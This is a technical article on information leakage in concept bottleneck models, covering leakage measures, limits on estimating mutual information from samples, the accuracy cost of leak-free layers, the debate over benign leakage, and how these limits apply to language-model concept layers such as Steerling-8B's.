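| Model | Concepts-task score | Interconcept score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
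| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model leaks by far the least according to these scores, but its predictions bypass its concepts until a user intervenes. The scores measure only leakage through the concept values, so they miss information that reaches the predictions by another route.

The same researchers showed the problem with a simple test, in which they intervened on each model using its own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changes none of the answers, so a model that relied only on them should stay just as accurate. On the robots where the researchers intervened, accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points for the energy-based model and 18 for the concept embedding model. The ordinary model lost no accuracy, although its concepts-task score was about 30 times that of the energy-based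 model.

The losses could be much larger when software supplied the concept labels. With labels from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the energy-based model lost 44.5 points. When the researchers corrected every concept in a model trained on CLIP's labels for 25 bird species, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5%.

This test needs no list of hidden attributes, but it detects only information that affects the model's predictions. A layer could pass it while carrying much information that the task head does not use but another network could read.

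### Samples can prove only a few dozen bits

All of these methods estimate leakage without a guarantee. A stronger method would take N samples and return a lower bound on the true mutual information, in bits, that holds with high confidence for any data distribution. McAllester and Stratos prove that no such bound can be large.

Their theorem concerns any method whose lower bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. Given at least 50 samples from any distribution, the bound it returns is, at least 96% of the time, no more than

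2 ln N + 5 nats.

The proof constructs a second distribution that has low entropy but produces samples that look the same.

1. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also one on entropy. It is enough to consider discrete variables, because fine enough rounding preserves as much of the mutual information between continuous ones as we like.
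2. Take any distribution and rank its outcomes from most to least likely. Leave the first 34N² as they are, and spread all the remaining probability evenly over only 34N² others. The new distribution has at most 68N² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(68N²), or 2 ln N + 4.2 nats.
3. In N draws from either distribution, the chance of seeing any of the altered outcomes twice is at most about 1.5%. If none appears twice, the pattern of repeats in the sample gives no sign of which distribution it came from.
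4. The bound must be correct for the new distribution, so it can rarely exceed 2 ln N + 4.2 nats there. The samples look the same, so it can rarely exceed that figure for the original distribution either.

Leakage can't exceed the entropy of the data either, so the same limit applies to it. With all 11,788 bird photographs, a guaranteed lower bound could reach at most about 34 bits. A million photographs would raise this to 47 bits. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of bits, as Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, emphasise. Proving a leak of 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion samples. For 4,866 bits, the average gain from a single vector in the experiments of Kuratov and colleagues, the number of samples would have more than 700 digits. (Their figure measures how much the vector reduced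 one model's uncertainty about a text, so it isn't a bound of this kind.)

The theorem therefore rules out proving from samples alone that a leak is very large, but it still allows a proof that a leak exists, since showing that one bit about the background gets through is enough.

Estimates without a guarantee can exceed this limit. McAllester and Stratos tested several on pairs of Gaussian vectors whose mutual information they could calculate exactly. They trained the methods on batches of 128 samples, and ln 128 is 4.85. The table gives the results in nats.

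| True value | Contrastive predictive coding | MINE | Difference of two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 18.4 | 4.8 | 9.4 | 18.4 |
| 106.3 | 4.9 | 34.6 | 104.2 |

The first two methods maximise a lower bound on mutual information, and the estimate from contrastive predictive coding can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples it compares. The last method subtracts one prediction loss from another, as the task leakage measure does with two classifiers. It did best here, but the researchers gave it probability models that suited the data and tuned every method using the true answer. When they applied it to English and German sentences paired at random, it returned −2.6 bits, though the true value should be close to zero.

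### Why samples cannot rule a leak out

Proving that leakage is small is harder than proving that it is large. Donoho describes a similar one-sided problem in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*. A sample can show with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but no sample can show that it has at most three, because a further peak may be too small to notice.

For leakage, fine digits take the place of the small peak. Ozair and colleagues point out that the divergence used to define mutual information can be large even when the data differ very little. Two layers that transmit only whether a wing is striped, as far as anyone can see, illustrate the problem:

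- The noisy layer outputs +3 or −3 and adds a fresh random number between 0 and 0.000001. This number has nothing to do with the photograph, so the layer leaks nothing.
- The table layer also outputs +3 or −3, but it takes the tiny number from a fixed table with a different entry for every possible photograph. Its designer filled the table at random. Anyone who has the table can identify the photograph.

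Suppose there are a trillion equally likely photographs, half of which show striped wings. Identifying one takes 39.9 bits. The label supplies 1 bit, so the table layer leaks the other 38.9.

Suppose a tester has 5,794 photographs, the size of the bird test set, with their labels and exact bottleneck values. The chance that any photograph appears twice is about 1 in 60,000. If none repeats, each table entry looks like a fresh random number, so a tester who doesn't know the table can't tell the two layers apart.

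Averaged over all the ways of filling the table, any method will therefore report less than 38.9 bits for the table layer almost as often as it does for the noisy layer. For at least one table, it must be wrong at least that often. So a method that is right 95% of the time for every layer must report 38.9 bits or more for the noisy layer about 95% of the time, even though that layer leaks nothing. The required figure grows with the number of possible photographs, so no finite upper bound holds for every distribution.

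The tester could run the same photograph through the network twice. The noisy layer would give two different values, while the table layer would give the same value both times. But a third layer could write a fresh random number in one group of decimal places and, in the next group, a table entry that depends on both the photograph and that random number. Its output would then differ between runs, but someone with the table could still identify the photograph.

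Ordinary training would not produce a table with a trillion entries, but a short encryption program could do the same job, because practical tests can't tell well-encrypted data from random digits. A tester could assume that the network is smooth, meaning that similar photographs get similar values. The upper bound would then depend on that assumption, which samples can't confirm down to the last digit.

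### Measuring with a known alphabet

The designer of the noisy layer doesn't face this problem, because they know that the tiny number comes from a random generator with no access to the photograph. An upper bound has to come from this kind of knowledge about the channel. The designer can calculate a capacity from the known noise and a limit on the signal. The leakage penalty used in training also gives a bound, because the designer knows the noise distribution. A fixed set of codes, or alphabet, gives a bound too, and measurement can then tighten it.

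A hard concept value has only two codes, for instance. Its leakage can't exceed H(Z|C), the uncertainty about the output for someone who knows the label, and this depends only on how often the output disagrees with the label. Suppose a tester finds disagreement on 4% of 5,794 test photographs. Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate below 5.6% with 95% confidence. The value's leakage is then at most

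−0.056 log₂ 0.056 − 0.944 log₂ 0.944 ≈ 0.31 bits.

This holds for any encoder, as long as the test photographs are a random sample of those the model will process and the value is still rounded.

The same method works for a whole layer. If each of 112 hard concepts disagrees with its label on 3% of the test photographs, and the tester corrects for making 112 estimates at once, the layer leaks at most 35 bits. Counting the possible codes alone gives a limit of 112 bits.

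## How much accuracy does a leak-free bottleneck cost?

The minimal concept bottleneck model lost 75 points of accuracy on the robot-arm images when it had no leakage that the researchers could detect. Some loss is unavoidable when the labels leave out information the task needs, and information theory gives a lower bound on that loss.

1. Someone who has the bottleneck values and the labels knows at least as much about the task as someone who has only the bottleneck values, so I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;Z,C).
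2. The chain rule splits the right-hand side into what the labels say about the task and what the bottleneck adds: I(Y;Z,C) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;Z|C).
3. The network computes Z from the photograph, so task leakage cannot exceed total leakage: I(Y;Z|C) ≤ I(X;Z|C).

Together these give

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;C) + I(X;Z|C).

A bottleneck that leaks nothing can carry no more information about the task than its labels do. Each leaked bit adds at most one bit of information about the task, and it adds none if it only describes an irrelevant background.

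### 200 species in 25 groups

Suppose there are 200 equally common species, and the labels divide them into 25 groups of eight. The labels supply 4.64 of the 7.64 bits needed to identify a species, so 3 are missing. A leak-free layer can reveal at most the group, which leaves eight equally likely species, so its accuracy is at most 12.5%. More generally, if the labels divide N equally common classes into K groups, the best leak-free accuracy is K/N.

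If the layer also passes on one yes-or-no feature that splits every group into two sets of four, it leaks one bit and the best accuracy doubles to 25%. A second feature that halves each of those sets raises it to 50%, and a third that halves them again raises it to 100%.

However, leakage is an average, and an average bit can buy more than a clean split does. Suppose a noisy layer transmits the group along with a guess at the species. The guess is right 62.7% of the time, and otherwise it is one of the other seven species in the group, chosen at random. The leakage is

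3 + 0.627 log₂ 0.627 + 0.373 log₂ (0.373/7) ≈ 1 bit.

The noisy guess uses its one bit to make one species much more likely than the rest. This improves accuracy more than using the bit to rule out four species with certainty, as a clean split does, because accuracy counts only the best guess. Fano's inequality, which relates the error rate to the remaining uncertainty, shows that no layer with the same average leakage can be more accurate.

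| Average leakage | Accuracy with clean yes-or-no splits | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 bits | – | 26% |
| 1 bit | 25% | 63% |
| 2 bits | 50% | 86% |
| 3 bits | 100% | 100% |

A leak of 0.1 bits could double the accuracy, so proving that a layer leaks no more than that does not show that leakage is unimportant to its predictions. A limit on the number of codes is stricter. If the layer has only two codes for each group, accuracy cannot exceed 25%, whatever the encoder does.

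### Complete labels can still be uncertain

If the concept set is complete, I(Y;X|C) is zero, and a layer that transmits every label perfectly loses no information relevant to the task. A layer can transmit the labels perfectly without leaking only if the photograph determines them.

Suppose two species differ only in whether their wings are striped, so the wing label identifies the species. The photographs are blurred and fall into the same four equally common kinds as before, which show a striped wing with probability 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9. Guessing the more likely species for each kind is right 75% of the time. But a leak-free layer can't transmit anything about such a label, so accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance, even though the labels are complete. Passing on the rounded probability restores the 75% and leaks 0.81 bits.

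Published models do not show the full loss of accuracy, because even hard models leak information through their mistakes. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested several models on the birds with all 112 species-wide labels, whose true values always identify the species. Two hard models that allow for relationships between concepts reached 67.0% and 70.6% accuracy, while an ordinary soft model reached 73.8% and an unrestricted network reached 74.9%.

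### Missing labels and misread labels

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares complete and incomplete label sets for the birds and the AwA2 animals, and its figures help to separate the two losses of accuracy. A linear classifier given the true labels shows roughly how much accuracy those labels allow.

| Labels | From true labels | Hard model | Unrestricted network |
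|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 | 100% | 69.6% | 68.6% |
| Birds, 22 | 84.9% | 47.9% | 64.8% |
| Animals, 85 | 100% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Animals, 9 | 76.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% |

For the animals with nine labels, even reading the labels perfectly gives an accuracy 16 points below the unrestricted network's, because of the missing labels.

For the birds with 22 labels, by contrast, the labels would allow 84.9% accuracy, which is more than the unrestricted network achieves, so the hard model must have lost most of its accuracy by predicting them wrongly. If each label were wrong 3% of the time, independently of the others, all 22 would be right for only 51% of photographs. A few mistakes probably matter less with 112 labels, because more correct labels remain to make up for them.

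Adding labels can therefore reduce the cost in two ways, by supplying missing information and by making mistakes easier to correct.

### Accuracy above what the labels allow

The bound also works in reverse. If a model predicts the task better than anyone could from the true labels, the extra information must have come from somewhere else. Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as this surplus:

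Λ = max(0, model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from true concepts).

They make an exception for models with a side channel (also called a residual channel), because it can legitimately carry information the labels don't cover.

They applied the measure to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of ten equally common types of clothing, shoe and bag. One label, "tops", covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, and another, "shoes", covers sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. The labels divide the ten types into six groups, so the best possible accuracy from the labels alone is 60%. An ordinary soft model reached 91.2%, a surplus of 31 points.

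This surplus implies a minimum leakage. On average, the labels leave 0.95 bits of uncertainty about the type. With an error rate of 8.8%, at most 0.45 bits can remain once the layer's output is known, so the layer leaks at least 0.5 bits.

Kalampalikis and colleagues removed the surplus by limiting which concepts each answer can depend on. In their model, the score for "T-shirt" depends only on the concept "tops". Without a side channel, accuracy was about 57%. It rose to 67.6% when they let every answer depend on every concept, and to 90.3% when they also stopped treating some concepts as mutually exclusive. They describe the restricted model as free of leakage, which is true by their definition. But its concept values are still unrounded numbers, so they may carry information that this task head cannot use.

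A surplus is harder to interpret when the labels are noisy. The labels recorded for each bird photograph supported an accuracy of only 37.5%, while a joint model trained on the same labels reached 58.2%. Saralajew and colleagues treat such a gap as a warning of leakage rather than proof, because a single annotator labelled each photograph and a network may pick up gradations of colour or shape that a yes-or-no label cannot record. They therefore regard 37.5% as the middle of a reference band.

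With species-wide labels, the test cannot detect leakage, because the true labels allow 100% accuracy and no model can exceed that. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* avoids this problem by ranking the concepts by how strongly they correlate with the task and starting with the weakest. The true labels of a few nearly irrelevant concepts predict very little, so the test can detect leakage if the learned values of those concepts predict much more.

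The most extreme surplus comes from meaningless or irrelevant concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in a common type of model with random strings of letters, and separately with terms from Roman law. Accuracy on a set of 100 kinds of object stayed above 85%. In these models, each concept score is a weighted sum of image features, and the answer is a weighted sum of the scores. This makes the answer a weighted sum of the features too, so the concepts' names hardly matter.

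Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step so that the two can't merge, which makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. This step does not limit how many bits the scores carry. They also train the model to imitate an unrestricted classifier, which narrows the accuracy gap without adding unlabelled units. If the labels are incomplete, any accuracy this training adds beyond what the labels alone allow must come from extra information leaking through the labelled values.

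### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argued at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage and learn to control it. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, labels are usually incomplete because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need, so a model that transmits only its labelled content will often be too inaccurate to use.

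The main experiment used the bird data, whose 112 concepts form 28 groups, such as wing colour or size. It kept seven groups chosen at random, which contained 22 concepts. A hybrid model passed on 22 soft concept scores and 500 unlabelled activations. The language model Steerling-8B also has a residual channel like these unlabelled activations. The comparison model passed on only the 22 scores, and its two halves were trained independently.

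| Model | Species accuracy | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled activations | 73.3% | 93.7% |
| Independent, 22 concepts | 47.6% | 93.9% |

The concept score is the chance that a photograph with a concept gets a higher value for that concept than a photograph without it. The hybrid gained almost 26 points of species accuracy and predicted the concepts almost equally well.

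Much of this gain may have come from compensating for misread labels, since 22 true labels chosen by the same procedure allowed 84.9% accuracy in the experiments of Marcou and colleagues. The hybrid does not exceed that figure, even though it passes on 500 unlabelled numbers alongside its concepts. The leakage became apparent only after a user had corrected several concepts, when the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 corrected.

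Espinosa Zarlenga divides each concept's representation into an aligned part, which an intervention overwrites, and a residual part R, which the intervention does not change. In this framework, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions.

- **Sufficiency:** the residual parts supply the information about the task that the labels lack, so that I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).
- **Localisation:** the aligned part of each concept adds as much information about the task, given everything else in the layer, as the true label adds given the other labels.

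With 25 groups of eight species, sufficiency requires the residual to carry all 3 bits needed to distinguish the species within a group, while localisation requires that it not also carry the group in a form that would make the labelled values redundant.

### A loss for corrected concepts

To encourage such leakage, the designer adds a second task loss, L_int, which measures how well the model predicts the task after someone has set every concept to its true value. For cross-entropy, the link to sufficiency is short. If the task head is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty that remains given the true labels and the residual:

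H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The data fix H(Y|C), so lowering the loss raises I(Y;R|C). The argument assumes that interventions leave the residual intact.

The loss does not directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to find simple solutions, and that using the corrected concept values already available to the head is simpler than encoding the same information again in the residual. In one experiment that supports this, a network trained with L_int but no concept loss learned to respond to corrections of 22 chosen units, and those units came to predict their concepts with an average score of 80.8%.

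The loss made interventions much more effective. Without it, correcting the 22 concepts did little or nothing to improve the accuracy of the hybrid with 500 activations, a joint model that passes on logits, or a concept embedding model trained without random interventions. With it, all three became more accurate as concepts were corrected. Results were similar for CIFAR-10, the animal dataset with nine labels and a dataset of 717 kinds of scene. One exception on the animal dataset was that soft joint models, which have no separate residual, began with higher accuracy than independent ones but lost some of it as interventions erased the leaked information.

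### What each side wants from the bottleneck

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the case against leakage with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Its concepts describe the tumour under the microscope, but treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes signs of spread in its value for tumour grade, a doctor who inspects the grade cannot see what the recommendation is based on. Correcting the grade may also change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. Almudévar and colleagues add that the chosen concepts fundamentally limit the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

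Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with the same concepts would not fully explain the decision either, because it would ignore the spread of the cancer. On this view, a partial explanation of an accurate prediction is worth more than an equally partial explanation of a poor one. Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that claims about lost interpretability are often impossible to test, because their proponents do not say how to measure interpretability.

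As one possible measure, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights that each model's head gives to each species. On average, the hybrid trained with L_int shared 4.3 of its five with the independent model. Two independent models with different random starting weights shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.0 with the independent model. The hybrid trained with L_int therefore appears to use its concepts much as a model without a residual does. But the comparison provides little evidence about the other inputs, since hundreds of smaller weights on unlabelled activations can together change many predictions.

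Some researchers take a position in between. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts well-controlled task leakage when concepts are incomplete but argues that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. Saralajew and colleagues want researchers to identify the sources of extra accuracy before attributing that accuracy to the concepts, but not to remove every source.

Part of the dispute disappears once we separate a model's accuracy and its response to corrections from what its bottleneck contains. The bound supports the claim that leak-free models can be too inaccurate to be practical when the labels are incomplete. Experiments have shown that a leaky model can respond well to corrections. Neither high accuracy nor successful corrections can establish that a layer contains only what its labels name.

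Benign leakage does not provide this last kind of guarantee. In the artificial world of sixteen photographs, suppose every combination of wing, beak and legs is a separate species. A layer passes on the wing and beak as labelled values, and the legs and background as a residual. The residual supplies the missing bit about the species, and each labelled value still adds 1 bit that nothing else in the layer provides. Both conditions therefore hold exactly, yet the layer leaks 2 bits, and the one about the background is irrelevant to the task. Sufficiency sets a minimum on what the residual must carry, but neither condition limits how much irrelevant information it can include.

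Kalampalikis and colleagues control how much a model relies on its side channel by switching the whole channel off at random during training. They recommend doing this often enough that the concepts contribute more than half of the model's predictive power. A user can also switch the channel off when running the model, which stops any information from passing through it but lowers accuracy. While the channel is on, a user cannot tell what it contains from its share of the predictive power.

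### When a correction makes the prediction worse

Even the claim about control needs qualifying, because *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that corrections can do unlimited harm when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already written that these two conditions alone do not make a model respond well to interventions, because its response also depends on the task head.

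A bird example illustrates the proof's construction. Suppose the model must predict a number that is the sum of 1 if the wings are striped and 10 if the legs are yellow. Only the wing feature is labelled. Each feature is present half of the time, independently of the other, and the encoder predicts the wing value incorrectly 5% of the time. The residual is one bit that records whether the predicted wing value differs from the true leg value. The head combines this bit with the predicted wing value to recover the leg value.

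Before any correction, the head always gets the legs right but is off by 1 when the encoder misreads the wing, so the mean squared error is 0.05. When a user corrects the misread wings, the residual stays the same, so the head compares it with a different wing value and gets the legs wrong. The prediction is off by 10 in those cases, and the mean squared error rises to 5. Yet the residual falls only 0.29 bits short of sufficiency. The harm can be arbitrarily large however small this shortfall is, because lowering the misreading rate shrinks the shortfall and raising the weight on the legs increases the harm.

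On real bird data, correcting concepts often raised the task loss slightly. Verghese and colleagues built 80 incomplete sets of 50 concepts, trained hybrid models on each and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198 without L_int and lowered it by 0.0019 with L_int. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before the first correction, which matters because users rarely correct every concept.

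Adding a penalty for any correction that raises the task loss reduced the share of orders with a harmful state to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. Harm was more common when the labels left out more of what the task needs.

### A residual that changes with the concepts

In the example with yellow legs, the harm arises because the residual doesn't change when the user corrects the wing. Marcou and colleagues designed their residual stochastic models to update the residual after such corrections. For each photograph, the network predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over the concept logits and the residual logits, including how strongly they vary together. When a user fixes some concepts, the standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian shifts the other concept logits and the residual logits.

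Suppose the logit for "striped wing" has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and its covariance with one residual logit is 0.5. If a user's correction sets the wing logit to −3, the mean of the residual logit falls by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The model then converts each logit to a probability and samples a yes-or-no value from it. The head receives only these values.

With 20 residual values, the model reached 68.2% accuracy on the birds with 22 labels, compared with 47.9% for the hard model. On the animals with nine labels, it reached 91.8%, well above the 76.2% maximum achievable from the true labels alone. Corrections still worked, and correcting all 22 bird concepts raised accuracy above 90%. That also exceeds the maximum for those labels, so the extra accuracy must have come from the residual.

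The training loss L_int mattered more when the residual was larger. Without it, correcting concepts in a model with 500 residual values left accuracy almost unchanged. With it, corrections improved accuracy similarly in models with 20 and 500 residual values. Marcou and colleagues caution that correcting a concept shifts the residual only if the network has learned a substantial covariance between the two, which training does not ensure.

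Twenty yes-or-no residual values can carry at most 20 bits in one draw, and averaging predictions over several draws raises this limit in proportion. Identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits, so even a single draw leaves ample room for other information. Espinosa Zarlenga's 500 unrounded activations, at 32 bits each, can carry at most 16,000 bits. Training with L_int changes how the head uses these channels but doesn't change either limit.

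## How do the limits apply to language models?

An image classifier uses its concept layer once per image. A language model can use such a layer either once, to plan a whole text, or for every token it writes. The same bounds apply in both cases, but running the layer at every token creates many more chances for leakage.

### A plan read once

Suppose one network reads a long document and plans a summary in five sections, choosing one of 64 topics, such as "cost" or "safety", for each section. A second network receives only the plan and writes the summary. The plan needs

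5 × log₂ 64 = 30 bits.

If the first network passes on the plan as a vector of 4,096 values at 16 bits each, the vector has room for 65,536 bits, more than 2,000 times what the plan needs. Even the 4,866 bits that Llama-3.1-8B gained from one such vector would be about 160 times what the plan needs.

A designer can instead pass on five topic numbers, which caps the rate at 30 bits. The first network may still assign a topic that an annotator would not, and these mistakes can leak information about the document. But the topics and the leaked information together cannot exceed 30 bits.

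This cap also requires that the second network have no other access to the document. If it can read the original text while writing, the plan is no longer a bottleneck. It can still use its own earlier words, because those depend on the document only through the plan, so grammar and fluency don't have to pass through the 30 bits.

### Small leaks over many tokens

Some models instead have a concept layer just before the output, where it runs at every token. Let X be the text the model has been given, C all the labels, and Z₁ to Z_T the layer's values at T tokens. The chain rule gives the total leakage:

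I(X;Z₁,…,Z_T|C) = sum over t of I(X;Z_t|C,Z₁,…,Z_{t−1}).

Each term measures only the information a token adds beyond the labels and the earlier values. If every token adds up to 0.1 bits, 500 tokens can leak as much as 50 bits. That is more than the five-topic plan contains, and enough for a password of ten random lower-case letters, which takes 47 bits. To keep the total below 1 bit, the average token would have to add less than 0.002 bits.

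Measuring each token's leakage separately and adding the results gives a less reliable total. If every token leaks the same fact, the true total is much less than the sum. If the tokens share noise, it can be greater, as in the earlier example where two values were each harmless but together revealed the background.

Someone who sees only the finished text may learn less than someone who sees the layer's values. With a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens, each token can carry at most 16.6 bits, so 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,300 bits. This limit holds for any model with that vocabulary, but it is far too high to rule out a 50-bit leak.

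### The choice of words

A plan written in ordinary language is easier to read than a vector, but its wording can carry extra information. "This section discusses cost" and "This part covers expenses" name the same topic, so the choice between them can carry one extra bit. With eight equivalent wordings for each topic, a five-section plan can carry 15 bits beyond its topics. A plan with 100 words that each have one suitable synonym could carry 100 extra bits that a person checking the topics would not notice.

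The designer can close this channel by having the first network output only topic numbers, which a fixed template turns into sentences. A separate program could also choose the wording at random, as long as it receives only the topic numbers. Paraphrasing the first network's own sentences protects less well, because the paraphrase may preserve some of that network's choices.

### How Steerling-8B predicts a token

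*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger concept layer in Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs with about 8 billion parameters. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and generates text in blocks of 64.

The company first built a labelling system called Atlas, which reduced about 500 million free-form tags to 33,732 concepts. The concepts include broad subjects, narrow technical topics and aspects of style such as tone. Atlas then labelled about 11 billion passages, each typically around 150 tokens long in ordinary prose.

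The finished model predicts a token in five steps:

1. The main network, called the backbone, computes a hidden state h of 4,096 values.
2. One head gives each labelled concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector. The model multiplies the vectors of the 32 most active concepts by their activations and adds them up to get k̂.
3. Another head does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, using the 128 most active ones. Their sum is û.
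4. The model subtracts both sums from the hidden state. The remainder is the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û.
5. The output layer receives k̂ + û + ε and computes a score for every possible token.

The output layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of three contributions:

score = labelled contribution + unlabelled contribution + residual contribution.

The labelled contribution splits further into one number per concept, so a user can see how much each concept raised or lowered a token's score.

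However, the fourth step adds back everything the concepts leave out. The sum k̂ + û + ε always equals h, so the output layer receives the same hidden state as it would without the concept layer. The labelled part alone can carry at most 876 bits per token, with up to 364 for the choice of 32 concepts from 33,732 and up to 512 for their activations at 16 bits each. With the residual included, the limit is again 65,536 bits.

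The concept layer also affects only the step from a hidden state to a token. When the backbone processes later tokens, it uses stored values from earlier tokens, and those values have not passed through the concept layer.

### What an exact sum leaves open

The sum would be exact even if the concept vectors were random, because the residual would make up the difference. Exactness therefore shows which channel a contribution came through, but it doesn't show that a labelled channel carries only its label.

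Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept whose activation also encodes gender. Suppose its activation is 0.9 in a text about a woman and 0.8 in one about a man, and each unit of activation raises the score of "she" relative to "he" by 10 points. The concept contributes 9 points in the first text and 8 in the second. If everything else contributes −8.5 points, the model favours "she" by 62% to 38% in the first text and "he" by the same margin in the second.

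The attribution is correct both times. A user who sees that "sports" contributed 9 points can work out the score without it. But the list of contributions doesn't show that the concept's value depends on gender. Madsen and colleagues classify this kind of leakage as a failure of the concept's description, since the calculated contribution is still right.

The way the model learns its labels leaves more room for such information. Atlas records that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but usually not where. The concept loss therefore combines the activations k_t of the passage's masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

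1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_n).

One activation close to 1 is enough to satisfy this loss, whichever token it belongs to. In a passage of 150 tokens, the choice of token could carry up to 7.2 bits that the passage's label doesn't contain. Some of this information may be useful, such as where the text mentions cost, but it is leakage if C is the label of the whole passage.

The labels can also be uncertain when the model needs them. Atlas labels a passage using its full text, but the model has to predict the concepts from the text so far and any unmasked tokens in the current block. The same opening could lead to a passage about cost or one about safety. As with the ambiguous photographs, a leak-free layer could transmit little or nothing in such cases.

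In steering, a user adds a concept's vector to the model's hidden states to influence its output. Madsen and colleagues had a language model score the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the chosen concept. The average was 1.07 after the main training run and 1.25 after further training that included steering. A concept's vector can therefore influence what the model writes, but this test doesn't show what else the concept's activation encodes.

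### How much runs through the concepts

Madsen and colleagues also measure how much of each prediction comes from the concepts. They take the absolute sizes of the three contributions to a token's score and calculate the share that does not come from the residual.

| Stage of training | Labelled and unlabelled concepts | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| Further training | 87.6% | 12.4% |
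| Instruction tuning | 89.3% | 10.7% |

These figures combine the labelled and unlabelled concepts, so they do not measure how much of a prediction passes through channels whose meaning was fixed in advance.

The residual can also be important even when the concepts' share is high. Suppose the labelled concepts add 5 points to a score, the unlabelled concepts subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share is then 10/11, or 91%, but their contributions cancel, so the net score equals the residual's contribution.

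After training, people can name the unlabelled concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) looks at which tokens each concept's vector favours. One concept favours British spellings, another favours words for "you" in six languages, and a third favours broken Unicode characters. On a coherence measure calculated from the model's representations, most unlabelled concepts scored about 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for labelled ones.

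Such names make the unlabelled channel easier to interpret. But they describe only the tokens a vector promotes, and the vector's activation may depend on much else in the text. Measuring leakage would also require labelled examples, which naming a concept does not provide.

A separate training loss penalises linear correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts to reduce their overlap. The measured overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during further training, then rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning. As with concept whitening, an overlap of zero would not rule out leakage. The labelled part could also carry extra information that the unlabelled part lacks.

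### True labels during training

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their training can cause leakage. As in joint training of image models, the language-modelling loss can cause the predicted activations to encode extra information.

Madsen and colleagues partly address this by replacing the predicted activations with the true labels during some of the training. During those steps, changing a predicted activation cannot change the labelled part that the output layer receives, so training on the language-modelling loss is less likely to encode extra information in those activations. Independent training, used for image models, always gives the second half of the model the true labels. Madsen and colleagues rejected this method because a language model has no true labels when it generates text, and it would not have been trained to use its own predictions.

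They therefore reduced the substitution gradually. The model received true labels every time at first, then half of the time from midway through the main training run. This share fell to zero during further training and stayed there for instruction tuning. By the end, the language-modelling loss could again act on every predicted activation.

An experiment with smaller models tested ending the substitution earlier. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the tokens its vector favoured. The average reached about 3.7 when the model being trained continued to receive true labels half of the time, but stalled near 2.6 when their share fell to zero during the main run. True labels evidently helped the vectors keep their intended meanings, while validation loss and benchmark scores were about the same in both cases. The rating doesn't measure leakage, because a vector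 can favour the right tokens while its activation carries extra information.

### Removing the residual

The residual is the most obvious route for unlabelled information, so Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without it, with 1.5 billion parameters excluding token embeddings. Its output layer received only k̂ + û. Its validation loss was higher than the ordinary version's throughout training. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible of four endings to a passage, its accuracy levelled off near 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary version. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model without a residual kept about half of the ordinary version's advantage over guessing.

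In this version, the concepts accounted for 100% of each prediction, but only because there was no other channel. Madsen and colleagues judged the loss of ability too large and kept the residual in Steerling-8B.

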